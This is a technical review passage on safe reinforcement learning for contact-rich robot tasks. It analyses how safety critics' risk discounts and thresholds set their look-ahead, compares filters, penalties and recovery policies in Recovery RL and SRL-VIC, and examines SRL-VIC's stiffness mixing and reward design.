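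Oversampling violations during training would speed up learning but distort the risk estimate. If the program sampled each violation ten times as often as each safe transition, a push with a true risk of 0.1 would get a score of about 0.53. The score may still be acceptable as a warning signal, but it would no longer be a probability, and the threshold would need a different value.

The way researchers set up data collection can cause a similar distortion. SRL-VIC's critic receives the measured wrench and the proposed action but not the arm's position, because Zhang and colleagues did not want it to memorise where the walls were. This makes the critic easier to use in a different maze, but in free space the measured wrench is nearly the same whether the nearest wall is 2 mm or 20 mm away. The critic's score for a large move from free space is therefore an average over the wall distances in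 the data, and it would rise if the six starting points were closer to the walls.

The staged moves may also teach the critic much more about striking a wall than about what happens when an arm already pressing against one pushes harder. The description suggests that each recorded transition starts afresh at one of the six points. If so, the data contain many moves that end in contact and few that begin in it. The critic would have to learn the effects of pushing harder during the task, when it continues to train on new experience.

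Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how much offline data matters by removing parts of their system in the object extraction task. Without pre-training, the system performed much worse. Performance fell far less when they froze the critic and the recovery policy after pre-training. The system still did well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000, and got markedly worse only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set had the same share of violations as the full one, it contained only about 18. A small number of staged violations may therefore be enough when they resemble those the robot would otherwise cause, though a single simulated task is weak evidence for a general rule.

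### How many steps ahead a violation counts

Once the critic has a discount and the filter has a threshold, simple arithmetic shows how early the filter can intervene. An exact critic scores a violation that is certain to happen in k steps as γ_risk^k. The filter rejects an action only if its score is above ε_risk, so it reacts to a certain violation only while

γ_risk^k > ε_risk, or k < ln ε_risk / ln γ_risk

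In Recovery RL's first navigation task, the discount is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. A violation that is certain to happen in five steps scores 0.33 and triggers the filter, but one six steps away scores 0.26, so the filter allows the action. The table applies the same calculation to other published pairs of discount and threshold. For the object extraction tasks, it uses the version of Recovery RL whose recovery policy is a neural network.

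| System and task | γ_risk | ε_risk | Look-ahead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL, first navigation task | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Recovery RL, second navigation task | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Recovery RL, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Recovery RL, object extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Recovery RL, object extraction near a moving arm | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Recovery RL, real surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |
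| SQRL, default values | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Bresa, maze | 0.675 | 0.45 | 2 |
| SRL-VIC, maze | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0 |

These figures follow from the published numbers and the equation. They show what the designers' choices would achieve if the critic learned the risk exactly. A trained network may react earlier or later.

A two-step look-ahead is enough only for a robot that can stop within two steps. With the maze's discount of 0.5 and threshold of 0.15, an action that makes a collision three steps later unavoidable scores 0.125, and the filter approves it. One step later the score is 0.25 and the recovery policy takes over, but it can no longer prevent the collision. This may explain some of the violations in Recovery RL's simulated tasks, most of which happened with the recovery policy already in control. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that when the critic's warning comes too late, their count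 attributes the resulting violation to the recovery policy.

The look-ahead is even shorter when a violation is possible but not certain. A violation with probability p in k steps scores p · γ_risk^k. With a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, a violation at the next step triggers the filter only if its probability is above 37.5 per cent, and one five steps away must have a probability above 92 per cent. A threshold of 0.3 can therefore allow actions with more than a 30 per cent risk of violation.

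Small risks that recur at every step can also pass. Suppose each action has a 10 per cent chance of causing a violation, regardless of what happened before. With the same discount and threshold, the exact score settles at

Q = γ_risk · h / (1 − γ_risk · (1 − h)) = 0.08 / 0.28 = 0.29

where h is the chance per step. The filter accepts every action, although 88 per cent of episodes lasting 20 steps would end in a violation.

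The threshold thus controls both how much risk the system accepts and how far ahead it reacts. Srinivasan and colleagues varied it in a simulated task where the robot could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer path around them. At a threshold of 0.2, the robot took the bridge, and at 0.05 it went around. Lowering the threshold reduces the acceptable risk, which is the use they present for it, but at this task's discount of 0.65 it also extends the look-ahead from three steps to six. The experiment therefore does not show which effect changed the robot's route.

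### SRL-VIC's published values

The last row of the table contains a zero because SRL-VIC's risk threshold (0.7) is higher than its risk discount (0.65), according to the values Zhang and colleagues report. In the equation as they and Thananjeyan and colleagues write it, c describes the current state. If that state is safe, c is 0 and the score is the discount times the expected score of the next step. That expected score can't exceed 1, so any action from a safe state scores at most 0.65. An exact critic would therefore reach the threshold only after the force had exceeded its limit, when the episode is already over.

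The result changes if c describes the state that the action leads to. The equation then becomes

Q_risk(s, a) = E[ c′ + (1 − c′) · γ_risk · Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

where c′ is 1 if the next state violates the constraint. An action certain to cause a violation immediately now scores 1 instead of γ_risk, and every look-ahead in the table grows by one step. For SRL-VIC it grows from zero steps to one.

Let p be the probability that the proposed action causes a violation at once, and V the expected score of the following step if it doesn't. The filter triggers when

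p + (1 − p) · 0.65 · V > 0.7

If the arm would be safe afterwards, V is 0, and p has to be above 0.7. If a violation would be certain at the following step even with the recovery policy in control, V is 1, and the condition becomes 0.35p > 0.05, so p has to be above 1/7. The probability of a violation at the next step that is needed to trigger the filter therefore lies between about 14 and 70 per cent, depending on what would follow. A violation that is impossible at the next step but certain at the one after scores 0.65, which is below the 0.7 threshold, so it does not trigger the filter.

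The published procedures mostly support this second convention. The algorithm published by Thananjeyan and colleagues resets the robot before it can act from a violating state, so every transition it stores during the task starts in a safe state. If c described that state, it would always be 0, and the critic could learn nothing from new violations. SRL-VIC builds on the released Recovery RL code, so it probably labels violations the same way.

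SRL-VIC's offline data support the same reading. The script caused violations by moving the arm into a wall, so the label makes sense only if it describes the result of the move. The flowchart for Bresa in Zhang's thesis also shows the program executing the action before the cost is returned. Zhang and colleagues counted fewer violations during training with the critic and recovery policy than without them. That would be hard to explain if the filter never intervened, although errors in a learned critic could also push some scores above 0.7.

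The thesis does not settle which values the experiments used. Its chapter on SRL-VIC repeats the equation, with c describing the current state, but omits the original paper's discount of 0.65 and threshold of 0.7. An appendix gives a default threshold of 0.3. With a discount of 0.65, the critic would then look ahead two steps under the equation as written, or three if c describes the state reached. However, the appendix also differs from the thesis's chapters on other values. It lists a threshold of 0.7 for Bresa, where the chapter gives 0.45, and a reward discount of 0.99 for SRL-VIC, where the chapter gives 0.9. The original paper's pair therefore remains the best evidence of the values used.

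A one-step look-ahead may be less limiting in this maze than it sounds. The peg has 20 mm of free space across the channel, and one action can move its target by up to 30 mm in each direction. One action can therefore take the peg from one wall into the other, and many violations probably begin and end within one step. The next action can also withdraw the target, so the arm does not need several steps to stop. One step would be too few if the peg jammed gradually and the force built up over several actions, each of which looked acceptable on its own.

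The high threshold is a greater concern. Before contact, the critic has no information about how near the wall is, so an accurate score for a large, stiff move is the share of such moves that end in a violation. If no further danger follows the move, that share must exceed 70 per cent to trigger the filter. In the offline data, fewer than one in 200 of the staged moves caused a violation. Large moves at high stiffness surely caused violations more often than average, but probably not 70 per cent of the time when they started in free space. The filter is more likely to help once the arm is touching something and the wrench provides a warning.

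The filter would also accept repeated moderate risks. If every action had a 44 per cent chance of causing a violation, an exact critic with SRL-VIC's settings would give each a score of 0.69, even when c describes the state reached. The filter would accept them all, and about 94 per cent of episodes would end in a violation within five steps. In contrast, the trained system's final policy completed 100 simulated runs without a violation. Since the filter permits far greater risks, this result is probably due largely to the task policy and the controller.

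### Why a higher discount is not the answer

With a threshold of 0.3, raising the discount γ_risk to 0.99 would extend the critic's look-ahead to 119 steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critic's scores across the navigation tasks at several discounts and found that higher values made the scores rise more gradually towards obstacles, which gave earlier warning. When the discount was too high, however, high scores covered so much of the space that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

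This is partly because a higher discount moves an exact critic's scores closer together. At a discount of 0.65, a violation that is certain to happen scores 0.65 one step away and 0.01 ten steps away. At 0.99, it scores 0.99 and 0.90. An error of 0.1 is enough to confuse the two situations at 0.99 but would hardly matter at 0.65. In a narrow maze, where some wall is always within ten steps, nearly every state would score high at 0.99 under a policy that still collides often.

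Errors also accumulate. Each target contains an estimate for the next step, which in turn came from an estimate for the step after that. If every target is too high by a small amount e, the final score can be too high by as much as

e + γ_risk · e + γ_risk² · e + … = e / (1 − γ_risk)

An error of 0.01 at each step can grow to 0.03 at a discount factor of 0.65, 0.05 at 0.8, and 1, the full range of the scale, at 0.99. Taking the larger of two critics' estimates introduces a small upward error of this kind at every step, so a precaution that is harmless at a low discount factor could overwhelm the estimate at a high one.

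An intermediate risk discount tends to work best. Zhang tried values from 0.5 to 0.85 in a simulated navigation task, with 24 training runs of 120 episodes at each setting. Bresa's ratio of successes to violations was highest at a risk discount of 0.75, while the best reward discount was 0.95. He attributes this difference to safety depending on more immediate effects than the task does. For the maze, he used a risk discount of 0.675 and a reward discount of 0.9. At those values, a violation ten steps away keeps 2 per cent of its weight, far less than a reward at the same distance.

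None of the systems has a discount based on the robot's physics, such as its stopping time. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and threshold separately for each task, choosing the values with the best ratio of successes to violations. This is reasonable in simulation, but on a real robot, testing poor values could itself cause violations. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend tuning both values during pre-training because tuning them on the target task would be unsafe. The chosen values then suit the target task only if violations there develop over about as many steps as in pre-training.

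Some recent methods replace the discounted probability with a different measure of safety. *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, by Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, learns a safety value from offline data using reachability, the branch of control theory that studies whether a system can stay within its limits from a given state. Such values usually record the worst point on the path ahead instead of adding up discounted violations, so they can show how close the system will come to its limit even when no violation occurs. In simulations of boat navigation and standard robot tasks, the method performed at least as well as earlier offline methods, with substantially fewer violations. It still learns its value recursively from recorded data, so it too depends on those data covering the dangerous situations.

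## Acting on the risk estimate with filters, penalties and recovery policies

A safety critic only estimates risk, so designers also have to decide how the robot uses the estimate. They can filter out risky actions, penalise them during training, or hand control to a separate recovery policy. The choice matters most when every available action has a high estimated risk.

### Filters, penalties and handovers

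A filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. If the robot chooses from a short list, such as five stiffness settings, the filter can mask the risky settings by setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest. Continuous actions can't be listed and masked this way, so SQRL draws actions from the policy until the critic scores one at or below the risk threshold. If a share q of the policy's actions meets the threshold, this takes 1/q draws on average, or 20 draws when q is 5 per cent.

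Resampling makes the critic's errors more dangerous. Suppose every push from the present state would break the force limit, but the critic wrongly accepts 2 per cent of them. A system that tests one push and stops if it is rejected would execute an unsafe push 2 per cent of the time, but one that resamples until a push is accepted would always execute an unsafe push, after 50 draws on average.

Some filters shift the proposed action instead of replacing it. In 2023, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, presented one that moves the action in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the critic's score fastest, until the score is acceptable or 20 steps have passed. (They are a different group from the developers of SRL-VIC.)

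A penalty acts on the policy during training. In the Lagrangian method that Thananjeyan and colleagues tested, the policy minimises

L_task + λ · ( E[ Q_risk(s, a) ] − ε_risk )

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the policy earns a high reward, and λ is the usual Lagrange multiplier. Nothing checks individual actions, so if the policy proposes a dangerous one, the robot carries it out. SQRL combines this penalty with resampling.

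A system with a recovery policy keeps the task policy's objective unchanged. If the estimated risk of the task policy's action exceeds the threshold, a second policy, trained to lower the risk, chooses a different action.

| Use of the risk estimate | What happens if every action scores above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Masking | No action remains, so designers must add a fallback rule |
| Resampling | The drawing never ends, unless designers cap it and add a fallback, such as the lowest-scoring draw |
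| Shifting the action | The robot carries out the last shifted action, although it still scores too high |
| Penalty | The robot carries out the policy's action, and further training may raise λ |
| Recovery policy | The recovery policy acts, and nothing checks its action against the threshold |

The recovery policy always supplies an action, but that action may be dangerous. Switching to the recovery policy can also delay the task unnecessarily. Recovery RL tests only one action sampled from the task policy and switches if that action is rejected, even if the next sample would have been acceptable.

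### Recovery RL step by step

Recovery RL begins with offline data that include staged violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues pre-train the critic on these data for 10,000 updates. If the recovery policy is a neural network, they train it alongside the critic, adjusting it towards actions with low risk scores. The robot then starts the task and repeats five steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
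2. The critic scores the proposal. If the score is above the threshold, the recovery policy chooses another action.
3. The robot carries out the chosen action and observes the new state, the reward and any violation.
4. The program stores two records. The task policy's record contains the proposed action and the reward, while the record for the critic and the recovery policy contains the executed action and the cost.
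5. The program trains the task policy, the critic and the recovery policy on their own records.

For the task policy, these handovers amount to a change in how the world responds. The probability of the next state becomes

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε_risk

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a_rec) otherwise

where a_rec is the recovery policy's action. In this altered environment, proposing a dangerous push leads to a retreat instead of a collision. The task policy can therefore pursue reward alone, using any standard algorithm. However, the environment keeps changing as the critic and the recovery policy learn. To apply the standard theory to the task policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues have to assume that the altered environment stays fixed after pre-training, whereas their algorithm goes on updating it.

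The altered environment is also why the program stores the proposed action in one record and the executed action in the other. Suppose the task policy proposes pushing 20 mm into an obstacle, and the recovery policy retreats 5 mm instead, which earns a low reward. If the task policy's record contained the retreat, the policy would learn that retreating earns little but nothing about the push, and it might keep proposing the push. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the record by storing the outcome of the retreat under the proposed push, so that the task policy learns that proposing the push brings no progress. Without relabelling, Recovery RL rarely succeeded at object extraction.

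Relabelling trains the task policy to treat dangerous actions as harmless. If a retreat reduces the reward only slightly, training does little to discourage those actions. Engineers therefore can't assume that the task policy is safe without its critic and recovery policy, even after long training.

Later researchers have handled these records differently. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) accept relabelling for off-policy algorithms such as SAC but argue that it biases on-policy ones, which learn only from the current policy's own behaviour. In their set-up, though, the handover depends only on the state, so the proposed action has no effect on what follows. Relabelling should therefore add noise to the update rather than bias.

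*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains the task policy on the recovery action, on the grounds that it is a better example than the risky action the policy proposed. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) also stores the executed step and mentions no relabelling, yet its robot succeeded in 83 per cent of its final attempts to insert a USB connector. Both systems rely heavily on demonstrations of the task, which may be why they can do without relabelling.

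### Learned and planned recovery

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a network that outputs an action directly, as in DDPG. The model-based kind learns to predict how the state changes and uses the predictions to plan. In tasks without camera images, it simulates 400 action sequences, keeps the 40 with the lowest total risk score and draws new sequences similar to those. After five rounds, the robot takes the first action of the resulting plan. The sequences are 5 to 15 steps long, depending on the task.

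Both kinds beat all rival methods in the navigation tasks, but in object extraction only the model-based kind did so clearly. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. This is plausible, because a network trained to minimise the critic's score will tend to find actions that the critic wrongly scores low. A plan adds up the scores of several steps, so it depends less on any one of them.

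However, the two versions also differed in their tuned settings. The model-based version had a higher risk discount in one extraction task and a lower threshold in the other. With an exact critic, it would have given warnings six steps ahead instead of four in the first task, and eight instead of six in the second. Some of its advantage may have come from these earlier warnings.

Li and colleagues found the opposite in four simulated tasks of pushing objects or kicking a ball. Their learned recovery policy led to fewer failures than planning in every task. In the ball task, 879 episodes failed with the learned policy and 2,023 with planning. But the policy had learned from 120 demonstrations of how to escape from near-failures. Their planner also chose the action sequence with the highest reward among those that passed a safety check, rather than the one with the lowest risk. Good demonstrations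 may matter more than the choice between learning and planning.

### The experiments of 2020

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated domains, with 10 random seeds for each method. In three, a point moves around obstacles in two dimensions. A fourth is a maze where the program's only input is images, and the other two are the object extraction tasks.

All five rival methods train a single policy for both reward and safety. One subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward at each violation. The other four use the same pre-trained critic as Recovery RL:

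- the Lagrangian method
- SQRL
- a method whose multiplier shrinks to zero on a schedule
- a method that subtracts λ times the risk score from the reward at every step

These four methods share the critic with Recovery RL, so the comparison mostly tests how best to use a risk estimate rather than how to learn one.

The main measure was the ratio

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

counted from the start of the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL traded violations for successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation. They also ran it on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. There the advantage was about threefold, but with only three seeds and two comparisons, the Lagrangian method and a policy trained without any constraint.

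The tuning may have favoured Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the risk discount and threshold that suited their own method, then used the same values for the other methods and tuned only those methods' penalties. This meant the critic was trained the same way for every method, but a threshold that works well for handing control to a recovery policy may work poorly for resampling actions. However, Recovery RL did well over a range of thresholds in object extraction, while the other methods were sensitive to the size of the penalty.

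As their ablations showed, Recovery RL needs its pre-training as well as relabelling, but not a large amount of offline data.

The ratio doesn't show how many violations occurred. A robot with 9 successes and no violations scores 10, and so does one with 999 successes and 99 violations. A robot that never moves scores 1, the same as one with 500 successes and 500 violations. When violations are rare, a single one can change the ratio sharply. With 1,000 successes, the first violation lowers it from 1,001 to about 500, while the hundredth hardly changes it. The ratio also doesn't measure how severe the violations were or whether they stopped as training went on.

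It also leaves out the hundreds of staged violations in the offline data for each task. The four comparison methods that share the critic used the same data, but the method with a fixed penalty needed no offline data. Staged violations may do less harm than uncontrolled ones, especially in simulation, but they still cause wear on a real robot.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also plot successes and violations separately. Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the next best method, or more often, in every simulated domain except object extraction near a moving arm. Whenever another method had fewer violations than Recovery RL, it also had fewer successes.

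### Danger seen and danger missed

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation happened. The table leaves out two navigation tasks in which Recovery RL caused almost no violations.

| Task | Already in control, model-free recovery | Already in control, model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Object extraction | 95% | 98% |
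| Object extraction near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot, seen through images | 0% | Not tested |

In object extraction, the critic almost always detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to avert it. The robot needs a better recovery policy or more time to react, so a more accurate critic would help little unless it also warned earlier. Late warnings from the critic may still explain some of these failures, since the figures include them.

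In every collision on the surgical robot, the learned critic scored the action at or below the 0.05 threshold, so the recovery policy never took over. With a discount of 0.55, an exact critic would have scored an action certain to cause a collision at 0.55 or higher, but the learned critic's only input was a small camera image. A better recovery policy would not have prevented any of these collisions.

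Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a human supervisor instead when recovery is hard to learn. This would suit object extraction, but on the surgical robot the critic would not have triggered a call before any of the collisions.

Safety critics may miss many unsafe runs in contact tasks. Shithil and Liu tested a critic, trained the same way as SQRL's, on recorded runs of USB insertion. It flagged 58 per cent of the unsafe runs under familiar conditions and 51 per cent after they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. In a simulated task of carrying a nut to a peg, it flagged only 23 per cent under familiar conditions.

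Their own critic also estimates how well its training data support each risk score. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, so the robot treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous. This raised the share of unsafe runs detected under familiar conditions to 82 per cent for USB insertion and 66 per cent for the nut. When the USB cables were rearranged, it detected only 57 per cent.

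### Later comparisons

The 2020 ranking has held only in part. Recovery policies still tend to do better than penalties in manipulation, though by smaller margins, and they have often done worse in other tasks.

Some of Recovery RL's poor results come from tests that left out important parts of the method. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found it much less safe than Lagrangian methods on two simulated driving tasks. In one task, it broke a speed limit at 43 per cent of training steps, against 6 per cent for the standard Lagrangian method. But the researchers did not pre-train the critic, and they used a discount of 0.99 with a threshold of 0.1. At those values, even an exact critic would trigger a handover when a violation was certain but still 229 steps away.

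The same group's 2023 comparison covered six tasks, with five seeds each. Recovery RL caused more violations during training than the Lagrangian method on five of the tasks, although the difference was negligible on one of those five. The sixth task was the only one with a robot arm, which had to push a cube past an obstacle. Recovery RL caused violations at 6.2 per cent of training steps on that task, against 10.4 per cent for the Lagrangian method, though the margins of error overlap.

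Combining a penalty with the action-shifting filter gave the lowest or joint lowest violation rate during training on all six tasks. In a speed-limit task, the final policy broke the limit in 0.6 per cent of steps with both parts, 5 per cent with the penalty alone and 39 per cent with the filter alone. The penalty brings the policy's proposed actions close to safe ones, so the filter only has to make small corrections.

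Recovery also depends heavily on how good the recovery policy is. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted Recovery RL to three simulated walking robots, replacing the learned critic with a fixed rule based on the body's height and tilt. They compared it with CPO, with a Lagrangian method and with their own method. Their method uses the same recovery policies, but it leaves the recovery steps out of the main policy update and imitates only successful recoveries.

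| Falls during training | Adapted Recovery RL | CPO | Lagrangian | SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,298 | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Ant | 51,987 | 838 | 3,586 | 866 |
| Go1 | 1,753 | 37,364 | 12,859 | 830 |

On Ant, the recovery policy restored balance only 70 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent on the other two robots. The adapted Recovery RL fell more often on Ant than an algorithm with no protection (37,600 falls). SafeExplorer fell far less often with the same recovery policy, which suggests that how the task policy learns from recoveries also matters. However, training Ant's recovery policy caused 17,723 falls, and including them reduces SafeExplorer's advantage over the unprotected algorithm from 43-fold to twofold.

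Results for filters and penalties on general benchmarks are also mixed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that filters can match or beat constrained methods on reward if they don't block too many harmless actions. According to *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), restricting a policy to an estimated safe set often makes it too cautious, while off-policy Lagrangian methods oscillate. In the *SteinGate* (2026) experiments, the Lagrangian methods stayed above their cost limit.

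Li and colleagues' manipulation experiments provide evidence for recovery policies but against Recovery RL's critic. They replaced that critic with a model that predicts the next few states and adds up the predicted violations. Switching back to the older critic increased failures in all four simulated tasks, by 92 per cent in the ball task. Their system also earned far higher rewards than CPO and two penalty methods that started from the same pre-trained policy, but they do not report how often those three methods failed.

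Shithil and Liu give the most direct comparison for contact tasks. They counted unsafe events throughout training and averaged the counts over five runs in simulation and three on a real arm.

| Task | Penalty | Recovery | Recovery with uncertainty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 281 | 220 | 154 |
| Carrying a nut to a peg (simulated) | 410 | 358 | 310 |
| Inserting a USB connector (real) | 37 | 35 | 15 |

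In simulation, recovery caused 22 and 13 per cent fewer unsafe events than the penalty. On the real arm, the two caused nearly the same number of unsafe events and had similar success rates, 68 per cent for recovery and 70 per cent for the penalty. Only the version with the uncertainty check was clearly safer on the real arm, and it still caused about 15 unsafe events in each three-hour training session.

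## Stiffness as a learned action in the SRL-VIC system

In most of Recovery RL's test tasks, the robot had to avoid touching obstacles, but in SRL-VIC's maze it has to make contact and avoid only excessive force. Zhang and colleagues kept Recovery RL's safety critic and recovery policy but made stiffness part of the action. The recovery policy can therefore lower the risk by moving the peg elsewhere, softening the arm, or both.

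### Four numbers for each action

An action consists of two displacements and two stiffness values. The displacements, Δx and Δy, place the target relative to the peg's current position, and each lies between −3 and 3 cm. The stiffness values lie between 300 and 1,000 N/m. Zhang and colleagues call them K_x and K_y, but K₁ and K₂ are less misleading names, because the controller does not apply them directly to the x and y axes. It first mixes them according to the direction of the move:

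K*_x = K₁ · |Δx| / L + K₂ · |Δy| / L

K*_y = K₁ · |Δy| / L + K₂ · |Δx| / L

where L is the length of the move, √(Δx² + Δy²).

K₁ is the stiffness along the motion and K₂ the stiffness across it. For a move along the x axis, K*_x is K₁ and K*_y is K₂. For a move along the y axis, the assignments swap, so the policy can learn one stiffness pattern for corridors in both directions. The trained policy learned to set K₁ high, which supplies the force to push, and K₂ low, which lets the peg give way when it brushes a wall.

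However, the formula raises the stiffness for a diagonal move. At 45 degrees, |Δx|/L and |Δy|/L are both 0.707, so each axis receives 0.707 · (K₁ + K₂). If the policy outputs 1,000 N/m in both directions, the controller applies 1,414 N/m, and if it outputs 300 N/m in both, the controller applies 424 N/m. The table shows the result for 1,000 N/m along the motion and 300 N/m across it.

| Angle between the move and the x axis | Stiffness applied to x | Stiffness applied to y |
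|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1,000 N/m | 300 N/m |
| 10° | 1,037 N/m | 469 N/m |
| 20° | 1,042 N/m | 624 N/m |
| 45° | 919 N/m | 919 N/m |

A move only 10 degrees off the axis increases the arm's sideways stiffness by more than half. At 45 degrees, the arm is equally stiff in every horizontal direction. This happens because the two fractions add up to more than 1 whenever the move is off the axes, whereas their squares would always add up to 1.

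The policy trained with this controller, so it may have learned to allow for the effect, and most moves in a corridor that follows an axis stay close to that axis. The formula matters more to an engineer calculating how hard the arm can push, because a limit based on the nominal maximum of 1,000 N/m would be too low. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) avoids this problem in a simulated insertion system. Its controller clips the requested gain to the allowed range as the last step, so the applied gain can't leave that range.

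SRL-VIC's developers later dropped the mixing formula. *Bresa* and *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025), which tests an energy-limited system in the same maze, instead rotate the spring to line up with the move. At any angle, the rotated spring has stiffness K₁ along the motion and K₂ across it, and its stiffness never exceeds the larger of the two. Taken literally, the formula in both papers rotates the spring the wrong way, so on a 45-degree move the arm would be soft along the motion and stiff across it. The error is probably in the notation rather than the code.

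The Imp-ACT controller of Zanetti and colleagues needs only one stiffness value, because it always stays soft sideways. SRL-VIC's second stiffness value proved useful in the maze. When the peg met loose obstacles, the policy stiffened the arm in all directions and moved it from side to side to open a path.

### What the critic may observe

Zhang and colleagues withheld the peg's position from both the recovery policy and the critic so that neither could memorise where the walls were. The task policy receives the position and the wrench, nine numbers in all, because it has to learn a route to the exit.

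A critic that takes the wrench as input, rather than the position, has to learn a rule that holds at any wall, such as that pushing left is dangerous when something on the left is already pressing back. A critic given the position could learn that moving left is dangerous 12 cm from the entrance, which would be true in only one maze.

The drawback is that the critic can't distinguish situations that produce the same wrench. As an earlier section described, it has no information about the distance to a wall until the peg touches it, and some ambiguity remains after contact. Suppose the sensor reads 10 N and the policy proposes a 3 cm push at 1,000 N/m. The force will rise to about 30 N if the peg is pressing on a wall, but will stay near 12 N if the peg is pressing on an obstacle that gives way at 12 N. The torques may help distinguish the two cases if walls and obstacles touch the peg at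 different heights, but otherwise the critic has to give both pushes the same score.

The first push exceeds a force limit of 20 N, and the second does not. If half of such contacts in the critic's data were with walls, and nothing dangerous followed the harmless pushes, the exact score would be about 0.5. This is below SRL-VIC's published threshold of 0.7, so the filter would accept the push in both cases.

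A single wrench reading also doesn't show how fast the peg is moving or whether the force is rising or falling. A peg that has just touched a wall while moving fast can give the same reading as one resting against it, although the force on the first is about to rise.

The recovery policy has the same limited information. It can learn to retreat to the right if a wall presses on the peg from the left. But if the critic rejects a long, stiff move in free space, the wrench doesn't indicate where to go instead, so the best general response is a shorter or softer move.

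Force readings can be enough for adjusting stiffness. *Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2025) describes a robot that adapted its impedance using only the measured wrench, without knowing the shape of the peg or the hole. It inserted cylindrical, square and star-shaped pegs in all 30 attempts with each. With constant stiffness, it succeeded 30 times with the cylinder, 4 times with the square peg and never with the star. However, adapting to a force that is already present is easier than predicting the force of a future contact, which a safety critic has to do.

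Of the later systems from SRL-VIC's developers, the energy-limited one keeps the original division of inputs, while *Bresa* uses a 12-number state that includes position and velocity. None of these experiments changed only the critic's inputs. To find out whether hiding the position helps, researchers would need to train the same critic with and without position data, then test both versions in an unfamiliar maze.

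### A CMDP without an enforced cost limit

Zhang and colleagues formulate the maze as a constrained Markov decision process, with a cost function and a numerical limit for each constraint. However, they give no value for the cost limit, and their algorithm never uses one. The algorithm uses the cost to label the transitions that train the critic and to end the episode when the force is too high.

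SRL-VIC uses the risk threshold only to decide when to switch to the recovery policy. It has no Lagrange multiplier to keep the average number of violations within a limit, so the CMDP results in earlier sections do not bound how often it breaks its force limit. Zhang and colleagues do not claim such a bound. They place the system at "safety level 1", at which a violation brings a penalty and ends the episode.

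SRL-VIC includes that penalty in the task policy's reward. Recovery RL relies on the critic and the recovery policy for safety instead, so SRL-VIC in effect combines Recovery RL with the older method of a fixed penalty.

| Event | Reward | Ends the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | −100 × distance to the exit in metres | No |
| Force above the limit | −250 | Yes |
| Leaving through the entrance | −500 | Yes |
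| Reaching the exit | +1,000 | Yes |

An episode also ends after 500 actions.

Ending the episode weakens the penalty, because it also stops the negative rewards for being far from the exit. If the arm is stuck at a distance d from the exit and the reward discount is 0.9, staying there indefinitely gives a discounted return of −100d / (1 − 0.9), or −1,000d. Breaking the force limit at once gives −250 − 100d. The two are equal when d is about 0.28 m, so an arm stuck farther away than that would lose less by breaking the force limit than by staying.

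The simulated channel is about 70 cm long, including its turns, so this could apply to a large part of it. The final policy still learned to reach the exit without violations. Early in training, though, before the policy had found the exit, the penalty probably did little to discourage hard collisions, so preventing them depended mostly on the critic and the recovery policy. In the energy-limited system, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on distance from 100 to 400 but kept the collision penalty at 250. The same calculation then gives a distance of only 7 cm.

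### How much force counts as a violation

The SRL-VIC paper does not state its force limit, but an appendix to Zhang's thesis gives 20 N for the maze experiments. This fits the developers' statement that they increased the limit to 40 N for the energy-limited system, which means SRL-VIC's must have been lower. It also fits the −10 to 20 N scale on a plot of the force along the main axis during runs on the real arm.

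There is reason to doubt this, however, because the appendix disagrees with the published paper on the risk threshold and the reward discount. It also describes the simulated obstacles as 100 g cylinders, whereas the paper describes three heavy balls. The appendix lists one limit for all the maze experiments, but *Bresa* used a limit of 30 N in the same maze.

The offline data are harder to explain. The developers collected them the same way for both systems, and the two datasets are nearly the same size, yet the energy-limited system's contains 1,363 violations, about seven times SRL-VIC's 185. The energy-limited system's higher force limit should have made violations rarer, so something else must have changed, perhaps the simulated contact or the way the controller applies stiffness. The 20 N figure is still the best available, but it is uncertain.

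The force limit determines which contacts count as violations, so violation counts from the 2024 and 2025 papers are not comparable. With a limit of 20 N, a 3 cm push straight into a wall causes a violation at any stiffness above 667 N/m. With a limit of 40 N, the same push is within the limit even at 1,000 N/m, so most violations would have to come from impacts or long diagonal pushes.

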